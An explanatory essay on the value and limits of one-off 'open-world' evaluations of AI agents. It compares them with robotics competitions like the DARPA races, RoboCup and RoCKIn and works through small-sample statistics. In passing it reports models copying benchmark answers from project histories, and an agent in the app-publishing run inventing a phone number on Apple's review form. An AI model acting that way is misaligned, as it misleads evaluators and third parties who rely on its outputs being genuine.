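# Lessons from robotics competitions for one-off evaluations of AI agents

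## What is a one-off evaluation of an AI agent, and why look to robotics?

A one-off evaluation is a judgement of what an AI system can do, based on one attempt, or a handful, at a single task. In 2025 and 2026 these evaluations became a common way to gauge the progress of the newest systems. Researchers at AI companies, universities and non-profit groups gave a system one large piece of work, such as writing a compiler, running a small shop or publishing a phone app, followed it for hours, days or weeks, and wrote up what happened. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) named the longer and messier of these tests "open-world evaluations" and defended their use in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*.

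Roboticists have judged machines in a similar way for much longer. Since the 1990s, they have entered robots in public contests where a machine may get one or two attempts after months of preparation. They have also argued about how much anyone can learn from the result.

### Agents, runs and kinds of test

A language model by itself takes in text, and often pictures, and produces text. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which the model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result and picks again. In Claude Plays Pokemon, a livestream that the AI company Anthropic launched in February 2025, a model played a video game this way. The scaffold, which some writers call the harness, is everything around the model that turns it into an agent: the software that runs the loop, the tools, the prompts (written instructions) and the memory. *Evaluating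 agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes a harness that runs a model through tens or hundreds of tool calls (requests to other programs) in one task.

A run is one complete attempt at a task by a robot or an AI agent. It may last a few minutes, as when an agent fixes a small bug in a program, or a week, as in the software company Cursor's project to build a web browser.

One kind of test for an AI agent is the controlled benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with fixed conditions and scoring that anyone can repeat. A well-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks checked by hand, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented. Each task gives the agent the code of a real software project and a description of a problem in it. The agent writes a repair, and automatic tests check whether it works. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark of the same type,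 with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, tests every model on these tasks with the same setup so that differences in scores reflect the models and not the conditions, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

A competition is a scheduled event at which teams' systems attempt the same task under rules and conditions the teams do not control. A robot race with a set course and date is a simple example. In a demonstration, by contrast, the people who built the system choose the task, the conditions and whether to publish. In February 2026, for example, Derrick Choi of OpenAI had the company's GPT-5.3 Codex work alone for 25 hours on a design tool, and it produced 35,000 lines of code. Choi praised the agent's planning, memory and checking in a write-up, but Kapoor and colleagues point out in the essay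 version of their paper that the write-up gave no substantive analysis of what the finished tool could and could not do.

### Why evaluators turned away from benchmarks

Benchmarks give every research group the same target, and the statistician David Donoho has called them the "secret sauce" behind fifty years of progress in machine learning. Kapoor and colleagues quote him and do not dispute the claim, but they argue that a benchmark score can now overstate or understate an agent's practical ability.

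Part of the trouble is saturation, when the best systems score so close to the top of a test that their scores no longer show which is better. The non-profit evaluator METR ran into this in early 2026. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about twelve hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had too few long tasks for a precise estimate, and for many of those METR had guessed the human time rather than measured it.

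METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still described those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Benchmark builders can add longer tasks, but they have to keep doing so, and a task that takes a person a week is far more expensive to build and to try out on people than one that takes an hour.

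Repairing an old benchmark has not been easy either. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explained that the company had abandoned the benchmark because some of its automatic tests were faulty and material from it had leaked into the data companies use to train their models. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The company withdrew its recommendation, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied answers from the software projects' histories.

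Kapoor and colleagues also argue that scores on even a flawless benchmark may rise faster than the wider ability they are supposed to represent. Building a benchmark requires specifying a task precisely and writing an automatic check for success. Reinforcement learning, which companies use to train models through trial, error and reward, works best when a task has both. So anyone who builds a benchmark has more or less built a training exercise, and some software, such as the evaluation platform Harbor, serves both purposes. Keeping the test questions secret offers only limited protection, because a company can train on tasks that closely resemble them.

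How much faster is an empirical question, but recent progress fits the argument. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and weaker results where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. This is equally compatible with inflated coding scores and with real gains in coding that have not yet spread to matters of judgement.

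Benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent that could do the task may run into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors), a limit on how many requests it can send, or a button that doesn't work properly, and the scoring software will record a failure. Nobody can watch for this across hundreds of tasks, but when there is only one, a person can clear the obstacle and let the run continue.

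One-off evaluations are also expensive. Anthropic's compiler project cost about $20,000, and Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on getting an agent to publish an app. At $20,000 per task, running a 500-task benchmark once would cost $10 million. Experts' time is scarce too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 of model use for each research project. The researchers needed specialists who could spend days on a review, and covered only two research questions. They grant that automatic scoring is objective, repeatable and cheap, but it limits evaluators to tasks whose success can be measured by a metric chosen in advance.

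Saturation and training on the test are reasons to use longer, messier and less familiar tasks, but not to attempt each task only once. Fifty runs of the compiler project would be better evidence than one. Only the cost argument explains why evaluators do so few runs, and it doesn't make those runs more informative.

Kapoor and colleagues also defend small samples on the grounds that evaluators need many runs to measure average performance but may need only one good run to learn the best an agent can do. This holds when the good run occurs, but if an agent succeeds one time in twenty, a single attempt will nearly always miss it. Finding the best case then takes more runs than measuring an average would. They recommend reporting success over many attempts where evaluators have the resources.

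### What counts as an open-world evaluation

"Open-world evaluation" is Kapoor and colleagues' term for a long, messy, realistic task that an agent attempts once or a few times, and that evaluators judge by reading closely what the agent did. They place it at the far end of a scale that starts with multiple-choice questions and passes through open-ended chat and automatically scored agent tasks. Five loose criteria mark it off:

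- Openness: whether the agent works among live users, services and platforms, or inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.
- Length and complexity: whether the task would take a person days or weeks, with many steps that depend on one another, or only minutes or hours.
- Number of tasks: whether there is one task, or few enough for close inspection, instead of a large suite.
- Human intervention: whether people may help during the run when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
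- Method of judging: whether evaluators mainly study the logs, the step-by-step record of the agent's actions, or mainly compute an average score.

No single criterion decides whether a project counts as an open-world evaluation. Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a small office shop with real customers and real money, plainly meets the criterion of openness. The compiler project does not, because it took place in a sandbox, but Kapoor and colleagues still count it because it was one long task with some human help and a qualitative verdict at the end. OpenAI's GDPval sets long professional tasks for experts to grade, which brings it close to an open-world evaluation, but many published results come from a version graded by a language model, and that version works much like an ordinary benchmark. An impressive use of an agent is not always an evaluation. Anthropic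 used agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser so that they could be fixed. Kapoor and colleagues would include work like that only where someone has documented the agent's part in it systematically and in public.

None of the five criteria limits the number of runs, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such an evaluation typically has a sample size of one, follows no common standard, and does not allow other groups to reproduce it cleanly. They do not claim that anyone can fully overcome these limitations, and they accept that a handful of runs cannot rank one model above another.

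They want open-world evaluations to give early warning. Something an agent manages once, at high cost and with people standing by, may be cheap and common a year later, and regulators or companies that hear of it early have time to prepare. A single success is useful for this purpose even if nobody knows how likely it was. It is much less useful when poorly documented, and in their survey of earlier projects almost every one lacked something basic: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or a report of cost and ability together.

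### The robotics events

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the best-known robot competitions of this kind. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross the desert from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. DARPA's *Grand Challenge* records that 15 finalists came through a qualifying round and none finished. In October 2005, five teams finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's team won $2 million with a time of 6 hours and 53 minutes.

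The DARPA Robotics Challenge, launched after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, tested robots for disaster work. At its finals in June 2015, robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve and climb stairs on a mock disaster site. Each team had one attempt on each of two days. RoboCup, a yearly tournament that began in 1997, has teams of robots play football. Its founders set the goal of beating the human world champions by the middle of this century. Each RoboCup team plays several matches, but against different opponents, so no match exactly repeats another.

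A desert race and a compiler project both test a whole system at once. A vehicle crosses the desert only if its sensors, software, steering and engine all work, and an agent finishes a long project only if the model, its tools and its memory all work. Attempts at either are expensive, so there are few of them. Both also draw public attention that an ordinary laboratory test would not, and in both, a team of people has spent weeks or months preparing the system.

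One-off evaluations of AI agents differ from robotics competitions in two ways. First, a robot that falls over may need repairs before it can try again, whereas anyone with the budget can restart an agent from the same point, so evaluators of agents have less excuse for stopping at one run. Second, DARPA set the course and the date for the robotics teams, whereas with AI agents the same people often choose the task, run the agent and write the only account, with little independent checking, as Kapoor and colleagues observe of the projects they surveyed. Many one-off evaluations of agents are therefore closer to demonstrations than to competitions.

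Robotics is worth consulting on three problems in particular, one of which is chance. A robot may cross rough ground that would have stopped it on another day, and an agent may find a good plan in one run and miss it in the next, so a single result doesn't show how often the system would succeed.

Human effort is another. A vehicle's win in a race depends partly on its engineers' choices, and an agent's success depends partly on whoever wrote its prompts, picked its tools and rescued it when it got stuck, though the machine usually gets the credit in headlines.

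The last problem is that failed attempts can go unreported. A company that tries a demonstration in private and fails can try again and publish only the attempt that works. By contrast, everyone could see that no vehicle finished DARPA's 2004 race, because DARPA had announced it beforehand and held it in public.

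## What have roboticists argued about competitions and controlled benchmarks?

Roboticists usually test a robot in the laboratory where they built it, on tasks they chose themselves. Sven Behnke argued in *Robot Competitions – Ideal Benchmarks for Robotics Research* (2006) that this makes it impossible to compare different groups' results. If one group's robot picks up cups and another's climbs stairs, nobody can say which group is ahead. Neither robot has had to work in a room that its builders didn't arrange, either. Behnke thought competitions could solve much of this problem. His critics thought competitions were useful for publicity and training but could not replace experiments. Other roboticists accepted much of that criticism and tried to redesign competitions to address it.

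### Behnke's case for competitions

Behnke objected in particular to "proof by video", the habit of backing a claim about a robot with a film of it doing the task. A film shows that the robot worked once, but not that it works every time or would still work in slightly less favourable conditions. He made the same complaint eleven years later in *Advancing Research through Robot Competitions* (Behnke, 2017), using a Boston Dynamics film of its robot Handle as the example.

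In a competition, the organisers, rather than the builders, choose the task, place and time. Every team therefore works under roughly the same conditions, away from home, and can't wait for a day when its robot is working well. The organisers also judge the whole robot. In robot football, for example, every team is measured by goals scored, however differently the teams have built their robots' bodies, cameras and software.

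Behnke, who wrote the 2006 rules for RoboCup's humanoid league and so had a stake in the matter, argued that RoboCup measures performance objectively despite the randomness of football. His evidence was that Team Osaka won the league's overall prize for best humanoid three times in a row. Three wins in a row are hard to attribute to chance, but they are weaker evidence about why Osaka won, because a team can keep winning through better motors, more money or more practice as well as through better ideas.

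He conceded much of this. When one robot beats another, he wrote, it is often unclear which component made the difference. A robot may do badly because something disturbed its cameras, its software made a wrong decision, or a motor failed, and these failures can look alike to spectators. He wanted organisers to add separate tests of subsystems and to require winning teams to publish a detailed technical description so that other groups could learn from them.

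A well-chosen task can narrow the possible causes of a failure a little. Behnke observed that a skilled driver in an ordinary off-road car would have had no trouble with the course of DARPA's 2005 desert race. The difficulty therefore lay mostly in sensing the terrain and deciding how to drive. A vehicle that failed had probably failed at one of those, which still leaves a lot of software to search for the cause.

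Competitions also make failure public. Anderson, Baltes and Cheng (2011) argued in *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* that scientists censor themselves when they write papers, and that readers rarely find negative results in the robotics literature. At a competition, everyone sees the robot fall over, and although they may not know why it fell, they can ask.

### What the critics objected to

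*Competitions for Benchmarking* (Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes experiments, which evaluate a specific hypothesis, from competitions, which usually evaluate the general abilities of a robot system. Suppose a group believes that a new foot sensor makes its robot fall less often. To test this, the group would run the same robot over the same ground many times, with and without the sensor, and count the falls. A competition's ranking can't answer the question, because the robots with and without the sensor come from different teams and differ in many other ways.

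*Bringing reproducibility to robotics* (2019), an editorial in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, sided with the critics. The editors praised competitions for building a community and giving young scientists a chance to show their talents, but held that competitions "cannot replace rigorous experimental research". They also criticized ordinary robotics papers, which often report one system doing one task in a proof-of-concept demonstration. They granted that getting a robot to work at all is usually an achievement, but said such demonstrations leave readers without a good way to compare the system with related work.

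Their preferred remedy was better reporting, which had made little progress by 2019. In 2017 the IEEE's robotics magazine had announced a new type of article in which a group would supply everything others needed to repeat its work, including code and data. Other groups could then publish their attempts to repeat it. The magazine had not yet published any of these articles by the time of the editorial, whereas competitions took place every year.

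Anderson and colleagues, who help to run a humanoid robot contest called HuroCup, complained instead that what pleases a crowd may contribute little to science. Organisers want to advance research, but they also need to entertain spectators, attract students and pay for an expensive event. Sony's AIBO robot dogs stayed in RoboCup long after Sony had stopped making them, which Anderson and colleagues attributed partly to the public finding them cute.

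In RoboCup's small-size league, teams fitted their robots with devices that kick the ball at great speed, and with bars that spin the ball so that it stays with the robot whichever way the robot moves. These devices have no equivalent in human football, but they win matches and are easier to build than software that plays well. Anderson and colleagues thought the league would probably never ban them, because the games are exciting to watch and because teams that have invested in the devices have a say in the rules.

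The rescue contests had the same problem. Under the 2005 rules, a team could raise its score by detecting one simulated disaster victim several times with different sensors. An operator could spot the victim through the robot's camera, then flag the same victim again with heat, motion and carbon dioxide detectors. This rewarded robots for carrying more sensors, whether or not they were better at finding people. Behnke had wanted competitions to get robots out of the artificial conditions of the laboratory, but Anderson and colleagues saw teams building robots to suit the rules, which were just as artificial.

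Teams' preparation could be very narrow. At RoboCup in 1999, a team showed that the centre lines were 2 mm wider than the rules specified and said its vision system couldn't cope, so one of the organisers repainted them at two in the morning.

Anderson and colleagues wanted to make competitions broader, not abandon them. In HuroCup a single robot had to enter eight events, including a sprint, a weight-lifting test, basketball and a climbing wall, and the organisers added up its scores. A special motor for throwing the basketball would make the robot heavier and so worse at running, so few teams tried one. The rules also deliberately left colours and measurements loosely specified. In 2004, about half the teams relied on infra-red sensors to get through the obstacle course. The organisers then added holes and gates that those sensors could not easily detect, and fewer teams used the sensors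 afterwards.

A broad competition makes it harder to get a good score with a trick. It doesn't help answer the foot-sensor question, because it still compares whole robots from different teams.

The philosopher Vincent Müller (2019), in *Measuring progress in robotics*, doubted that controlled benchmarks were the answer either. He warned of a "measure-target confusion", in which people come to treat a higher benchmark score as progress itself rather than a measure of it. A speech-recognition researcher told him that shared benchmarks had been extremely useful to the field but had also stifled it, because people designed their systems for the test and ignored what it left out, such as gestures and facial expressions. Kapoor and colleagues later made a similar complaint about AI benchmarks.

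Müller's deeper worry was that the more tightly researchers control a test, the less its results generalize. To repeat a test exactly, they have to fix the conditions, and they can then infer little about how a robot would perform under others. For example, they shouldn't infer from a driverless car's speed on an empty track how it would do with traffic. Yet roboticists mostly want machines that cope with variety. Müller concluded that the field needs a combination of good benchmarks, tests in real settings and expert judgement, and that no way of measuring progress will be precise.

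Müller also distinguished competitions in which robots compete against one another, as in football, from those in which each robot competes against a task. Nobody controls the opponent in a football match, so the score can't serve as a benchmark, but a task can if the organisers specify it closely enough for someone to set it up again elsewhere. He compared this with javelin throwing, where athletes who never meet can still compete for the world record.

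### Turning competitions into experiments

Amigoni, in *Using Competitions and Simulations for Robotics Experiments*, traces the view of competitions as experiments to *Recasting robotics challenges as experiments*, which Monica Anderson (a different Anderson from the HuroCup organiser), Chad Jenkins and Sarah Osentoski published in 2011. Others had a similar idea around that time. In 2010, AAAI, a scholarly society for AI research, held a challenge for robots that learn a task from a human teacher, and the organisers' stated long-term aim was to define increasingly challenging experiments for later events.

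The most thorough attempt was RoCKIn, a European Union project that ran for three years until the end of 2015 and held competitions in Toulouse and Lisbon. Robots either helped an elderly woman called Granny Annie in her flat or did jobs in a small factory. The organisers took both settings from RoboCup and tried to make the results hold up as scientific evidence.

They first divided the loose idea of replicability into reproducibility and repeatability. Reproducibility means that other people can get the same result from the same starting conditions and methods, which depends on documentation. Repeatability means that the result comes from a number of trials, perhaps at different times and places, so that chance is an unlikely explanation. A group can achieve one without the other, for example by publishing every detail of a robot that worked once, or by running a robot five hundred times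 in a laboratory that it never describes.

To make runs reproducible, RoCKIn's rulebooks specified the arenas down to the wall materials, the furniture and the flowers. Teams also had to record what their robots sensed and did during each run, and the organisers put the recordings online. In Toulouse in 2014, teams recorded 52 of 76 runs. The share rose from 10 of 23 on the first day to 20 of 22 on the last, so the teams seem to have got used to recording.

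RoCKIn also took up Behnke's request for tests of subsystems. Its task benchmarks tested a complete robot on a complete job. In one, "Catering to Granny Annie's comfort", the robot had to come when called, work out what she wanted, operate the right devices in the flat, and find and bring her the right objects. Its functionality benchmarks each tested one ability. For object perception, the organisers put ten randomly chosen household objects on a table at a known position, and the robot had to identify them but didn't have to find the table. The best team got the type of object right 90% of the time and the weakest 30%.

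*RoCKIn and the European Robotics League* (Lima, Nardi and colleagues, 2016) uses grasping to explain why robots need to be tested both on whole tasks and on their separate parts. If a robot has to drive to a table, find a cup with its camera and pick it up, a failed grasp may be caused by a navigation error that left the arm a few centimetres too far away. If people place the robot by hand and tell it exactly where the cup is, a failure is almost certainly the fault of the grasping system. But a robot whose parts all pass their separate tests may still fail at the whole task, because the parts work badly together.

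With both sets of scores, the project hoped to calculate how much each ability contributes to a task. It borrowed a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part:

Φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [ν(C ∪ {i}) − ν(C)]

Here *n* is the number of abilities, and ν is the task score for a given set of abilities. The sum runs over every possible order of adding the abilities to the robot. *C* is the set already present before adding ability *i*, so each term is the improvement from adding *i*, and Φᵢ is the average improvement.

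As an invented example, suppose a robot scores 2 with navigation alone, 0 with perception alone and 5 with both. If navigation is added first, it contributes 2 and perception contributes 3. If perception is added first, it contributes nothing and navigation contributes 5. Averaged over the two orders, navigation contributes 3.5 and perception 1.5. The formula requires a score for every combination of abilities, but a competition mostly produces scores for complete robots.

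Task scoring was simpler. Each task had lists of achievements, penalties and disqualifying behaviours, such as hitting Granny Annie. Referees ranked robots by the number of achievements, and broke ties first by the number of penalties and then by time. A robot that completed every step while bumping into furniture and dropping things therefore finished ahead of one that completed all but one step flawlessly. The designers wanted a finished job always to beat an unfinished one, but someone choosing a robot to help an elderly person might prefer the more careful machine.

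### What RoCKIn's best-run rule rewards

In 2014, each team could attempt every household task five times and every factory task three times over three days, and only the best attempt counted.

This rule rewards a robot for its best performance, regardless of its reliability. For example, suppose a steady robot secures four of five achievements in every run, while an erratic one has a 30% chance of securing all five and otherwise secures none. If the runs are independent, the erratic robot has an 83% chance of winning with five attempts, because it needs only one perfect run (1 − 0.7⁵). Its chance is 66% with three attempts and 30% with one. The steady robot averages 4 achievements per run and the erratic one 1.5.

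So when organisers count only the best run, extra attempts make a test more lenient on unreliable robots, not fairer to reliable ones. There are still good reasons to do it. Robots break down for mundane reasons, and in seven of the 76 runs in Toulouse the robot failed to start. A team that has travelled across Europe would like a second chance. The best run is also the right one to use if the aim is to find out what the best robots can do at all.

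Amigoni and colleagues wrote that it made sense to rank teams by their best run, but that researchers could use all the runs to check whether the differences between teams were statistically significant. They admitted that the 2014 competition had produced too little data for this. The runs were also not always repeats of the same test. In the speech-understanding benchmark, one team's accuracy at recognising the requested action rose from 0 to 11% and then to 43% over the first three runs, even though the organisers made the sentences harder each time. Something other than chance probably contributed to the rise, perhaps repairs between runs, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

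RoCKIn's successor, the European Robotics League, required somewhat more. Teams had to enter at least two tournaments a year, in approved test arenas or at larger events, and the league ranked them on their best two. Both results counted for a team that entered only two, but a team that could afford to enter five could discard its worst three. Extra attempts therefore still gave teams an advantage, but over a season instead of within a single event.

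RoCKIn made competition results easier to reproduce and interpret, but its organisers acknowledged that it made less progress on repeatability in its first year. In his slides, Amigoni classified several competitions by type of experiment. He classed RoboCup football as a feasibility experiment, which shows that something can be done, and the DARPA Robotics Challenge as a field experiment, which measures performance outside the laboratory. He placed RoCKIn closer to experiments that compare different solutions to one problem, and he classed none of the competitions as fully controlled experiments.

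### A defence of trials that test no hypothesis

In *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing*, Viola Schiaffonati (2015) questioned whether controlled experiments should be the goal, as these arguments assume. She argued that some valuable trials in computing have no hypothesis to test, and called them explorative experiments.

Amigoni and Schiaffonati, in *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics*, developed the idea for robots. An explorative experiment investigates what a machine can do and how it interacts with its surroundings when no theory is good enough to predict the outcome. The builders usually run it, and they use what they learn to improve the machine. They gain control over some conditions only after putting the machine to work. They may vary a setting to see what happens, or try the robot somewhere they didn't design it for.

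Engineers need to explore how a robot behaves even when they built it themselves. A robot has many interacting parts, and the world it moves through is harder to model than the robot, so they can't predict much of what it will do. An experimenter who insists on starting with a precise hypothesis might never discover which hypotheses are worth testing.

Amigoni and Schiaffonati read eleven papers that had won awards at two leading robotics conferences between 2010 and 2015. They found many demonstrations, measurements, comparisons and explorations, but hardly anything that fully qualified as a controlled experiment. The sample is small and unusual, but if the field's most admired work seldom meets that standard, either the field has low standards or the standard doesn't suit all of its work. Amigoni and Schiaffonati lean towards the second explanation.

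I find their argument persuasive on how researchers learn about a new machine, but much less persuasive on why outsiders should believe a claim about it.

The builders decide what to try and when to stop. Amigoni and Schiaffonati noticed that most of the eleven papers described only the final, successful tests in detail. They accepted that experiments that are hard to repeat could lead to over-optimistic interpretations.

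Much of what Kapoor and colleagues call open-world evaluation fits the description of an explorative experiment. Reading an agent's logs is a sensible way to discover a problem nobody had thought of, but it can't show how often the problem occurs.

### Robot tests in 2025 and 2026

The old argument is harder to settle with a fixed arena when robots learn from data. Their builders train a policy, the program that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and hope it will handle many tasks in many places. A fixed arena such as Granny Annie's flat would cover very few of those tasks and places.

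Some roboticists have responded by running laboratory tests more strictly. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by the Toyota Research Institute's robot-learning team, compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. The trials were randomised and blind, meaning that the person running the robot didn't know which policy was in control. That person sets out the objects before each attempt, and could otherwise favour one policy without meaning to. The trials took place in the builders' own laboratory, which Behnke would have disliked, but the team could use them to answer a specific question, like the one about foot sensors.

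In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues instead spread the testing over seven academic institutions that used the same type of robot, and let evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings. Each evaluator ran two policies on the same task without knowing which was which, and said which did better. The researchers used more than 600 such comparisons to rank seven policies.

Behnke objected to self-chosen tasks because each laboratory chose tasks for its own robot. In RoboArena, evaluators still choose the tasks, but they test both policies on the same task and don't know whose policy their choice might favor. RoboArena gives up RoCKIn's fixed conditions for more variety, which Müller thought benchmarks lacked. However, it produces only a ranking, so even the best of the seven policies may be too unreliable to use.

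In April 2025, Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoid robots beside the human race. Wired reported that 21 robots started and six finished, and that the winner, Tiangong Ultra, took about two hours and 40 minutes, with one fall and three battery changes. The race had the merits described by Behnke and by Anderson and colleagues: a set date, a shared course and public failures. But each robot had only one attempt, so the race couldn't show whether the same six would finish again.

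Factory showcases give the builders more control. Suppose a company announces that its humanoid robot packed car parts on a production line with 96% success. A success rate is much more informative than a film of one good attempt, and a production line is more demanding than a laboratory bench, but the precision of the rate depends on the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the true rate is probably within about 1.5 percentage points of 96%.

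Suppose an outside testing firm puts a general-purpose language model in control of a simulated humanoid, gives it ten tasks, and counts 61 successes in 100 attempts.

These two imagined figures measure different things, so the company's 35-point lead doesn't show that its robot is better. The company's figure comes from a robot doing a single kind of factory work that its builders chose, while the other comes from a general-purpose model doing ten simulated tasks that outsiders chose. The averages also don't show how the failures were distributed. A factory manager would want to know whether a model that averaged 61% succeeded a little more than half the time at every task, or did six tasks almost perfectly and almost always failed the other four.

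## What does a single success or failure show?

One successful run is enough to establish that a machine can do a task. It shows very little about how often the machine would succeed again or whether a rival would do better, although people also use successful runs to support claims about both.

A success that shows something is possible is called an existence proof. The term comes from mathematics, where someone can prove that a number with some unusual property exists by producing one. Anthropic's agent produced a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run, and it could compile the core of Linux. That showed agents can build such a compiler, even if the next ten attempts fail.

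A single success shows only that the system can do what it did, which may be less than the headline suggests. Kapoor and colleagues think much of the argument over the compiler and Cursor's web browser arose because neither project specified what it was measuring. Both were impressive evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined job, but weaker evidence that they can write software for other people to use. Users complained, for example, that the compiler failed to compile "hello world", the tiny program that beginners write first, and that a welcome page hung.

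An agent with internet access may also succeed by finding somebody else's solution. It has still done the task, but it may fail at a new one that has no solution online.

### The arithmetic of a few runs

Suppose a system has the same probability of success, *p*, on every run, and the result of one run doesn't affect the next. The chance that it succeeds in all of *n* runs is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. If *p* is low, an unbroken string of successes would be a remarkable coincidence. To find the lowest success rate that is still plausible, statisticians commonly set the chance of that coincidence at 5% and solve for *p*:

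pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound. If the true rate were any lower, *n* successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The same reasoning gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for a system that fails every time.

| Number of runs | If all succeed, the success rate is at least | If all fail, the success rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
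| 2 | 22% | 78% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

A system could succeed on its first run and still fail 19 times out of 20, or fail on its first run and still succeed 19 times out of 20. Even a system that succeeds ten times in a row could still fail on one run in four.

The 5% figure is a lower bound, while the best guess after one success depends heavily on what someone believed beforehand. Someone who initially considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would, after one success, estimate an average rate of two thirds and be 95% sure that the rate was above 22%. After 20 successes, the same person would be 95% sure that it was above 87%, which is close to the 86% in the table. The starting assumption largely determines the answer after one run but has little effect after 20.

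The formula also assumes that evaluators report every attempt and that the attempts are independent. Independence is doubtful when an agent works on live services. For instance, if an agent submitted the same app to Apple 20 times, Apple's reviewers would probably notice. The bound applies only to repeats of the same task, so 20 successes with a simple breathing app don't establish a minimum success rate for a banking app.

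Luck alone seldom explains success at a long task, though. Suppose a job has 100 equally hard steps, and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would finish the whole job in only about 5% of runs, so if an agent finishes in a single attempt, that is evidence that it gets each step right at least about 97% of the time. The number is only an illustration, because real agents can go back and fix mistakes, and some steps are much harder than others. But an agent that finishes such a job must be good at the individual steps, although luck may still decide whether it gets through all of them in one run.

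Comparing two systems takes even more runs. Suppose agent A succeeds 80% of the time and agent B 60%. If each tries the task once, there is a 32% chance that only A succeeds and a 12% chance that only B does. Otherwise they get the same result. So when only one agent succeeds, it is the worse one more than a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 80 runs of each agent.

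### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

Nobody finished DARPA's 2004 desert race, and the vehicle that got furthest covered about 7 miles of a course well over 100 miles long. If we treat the 15 finalists as 15 attempts by one kind of machine, their underlying success rate was probably below 18%. But when DARPA held the race again nineteen months later, five vehicles completed the 132-mile course.

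The two results don't conflict, because the 18% limit applied to the vehicles as they were in March 2004, and their builders then had more than a year to improve them. DARPA also used a different course in 2005, so better vehicles may not explain all of the change, but an easier course alone could hardly explain the difference between 7 miles and 132.

The distance covered in 2004 was a poor guide to how soon a vehicle would finish, because distance in such a race doesn't rise smoothly with the quality of the machine. One fault can stop a vehicle at mile 7, and once engineers fix it, the vehicle may go another 50 miles before another fault stops it. So although the best vehicle covered only about a twentieth of the course, that didn't show that success was many years away.

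People could also have read too much into the success of 2005. Stanford's car averaged just over 19 miles an hour in a desert, without ordinary traffic. DARPA says the races helped create a research community that, a decade later, had made fleets of driverless vehicles a "near certainty", which is still short of a working service. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, 15 years after the race. By 2026 it was carrying passengers in several American cities.

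A taxi has to complete nearly every trip safely, on roads full of other people. The Stanford team had one successful run, but a company would need about 3,000 in a row to show with 95% confidence that its car completes at least 999 trips in 1,000.

### An agent publishes an app

Kapoor and colleagues produced an existence proof of their own in the first experiment of CRUX, their project for running open-world evaluations regularly. They tested whether an agent could publish an iPhone app in Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks already test programming, so they asked for a simple app and focused on the rest of the process. A developer has to set up signing certificates, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in compliance questionnaires and get the app past Apple's reviewers.

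The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had a virtual Mac, an email account, an account for storing code and an Apple developer account. The researchers told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would count unnecessary requests for help. They also told it that some requests, such as asking a person to solve a CAPTCHA, were fine, because they feared it might otherwise avoid asking for help it was entitled to. They counted the run as a success if the app was published in the store.

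The agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later without objections.

The agent made two errors. It couldn't find the login details it had received for the developer account, so a person had to step in. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for a real one. The app passed review anyway, and the researchers found the false number only when they later reread the logs. The finished app works, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

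The run cost about $1,000, of which only about $25 went on building and submitting the app. Most of the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent changed how it did these checks without being told to, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

By the arithmetic above, this one success puts a lower bound of only 5% on the agent's success rate. The agent also never had to deal with a rejection, so an important part of the process went untested. A company would need to know much more before handing its app releases to an agent.

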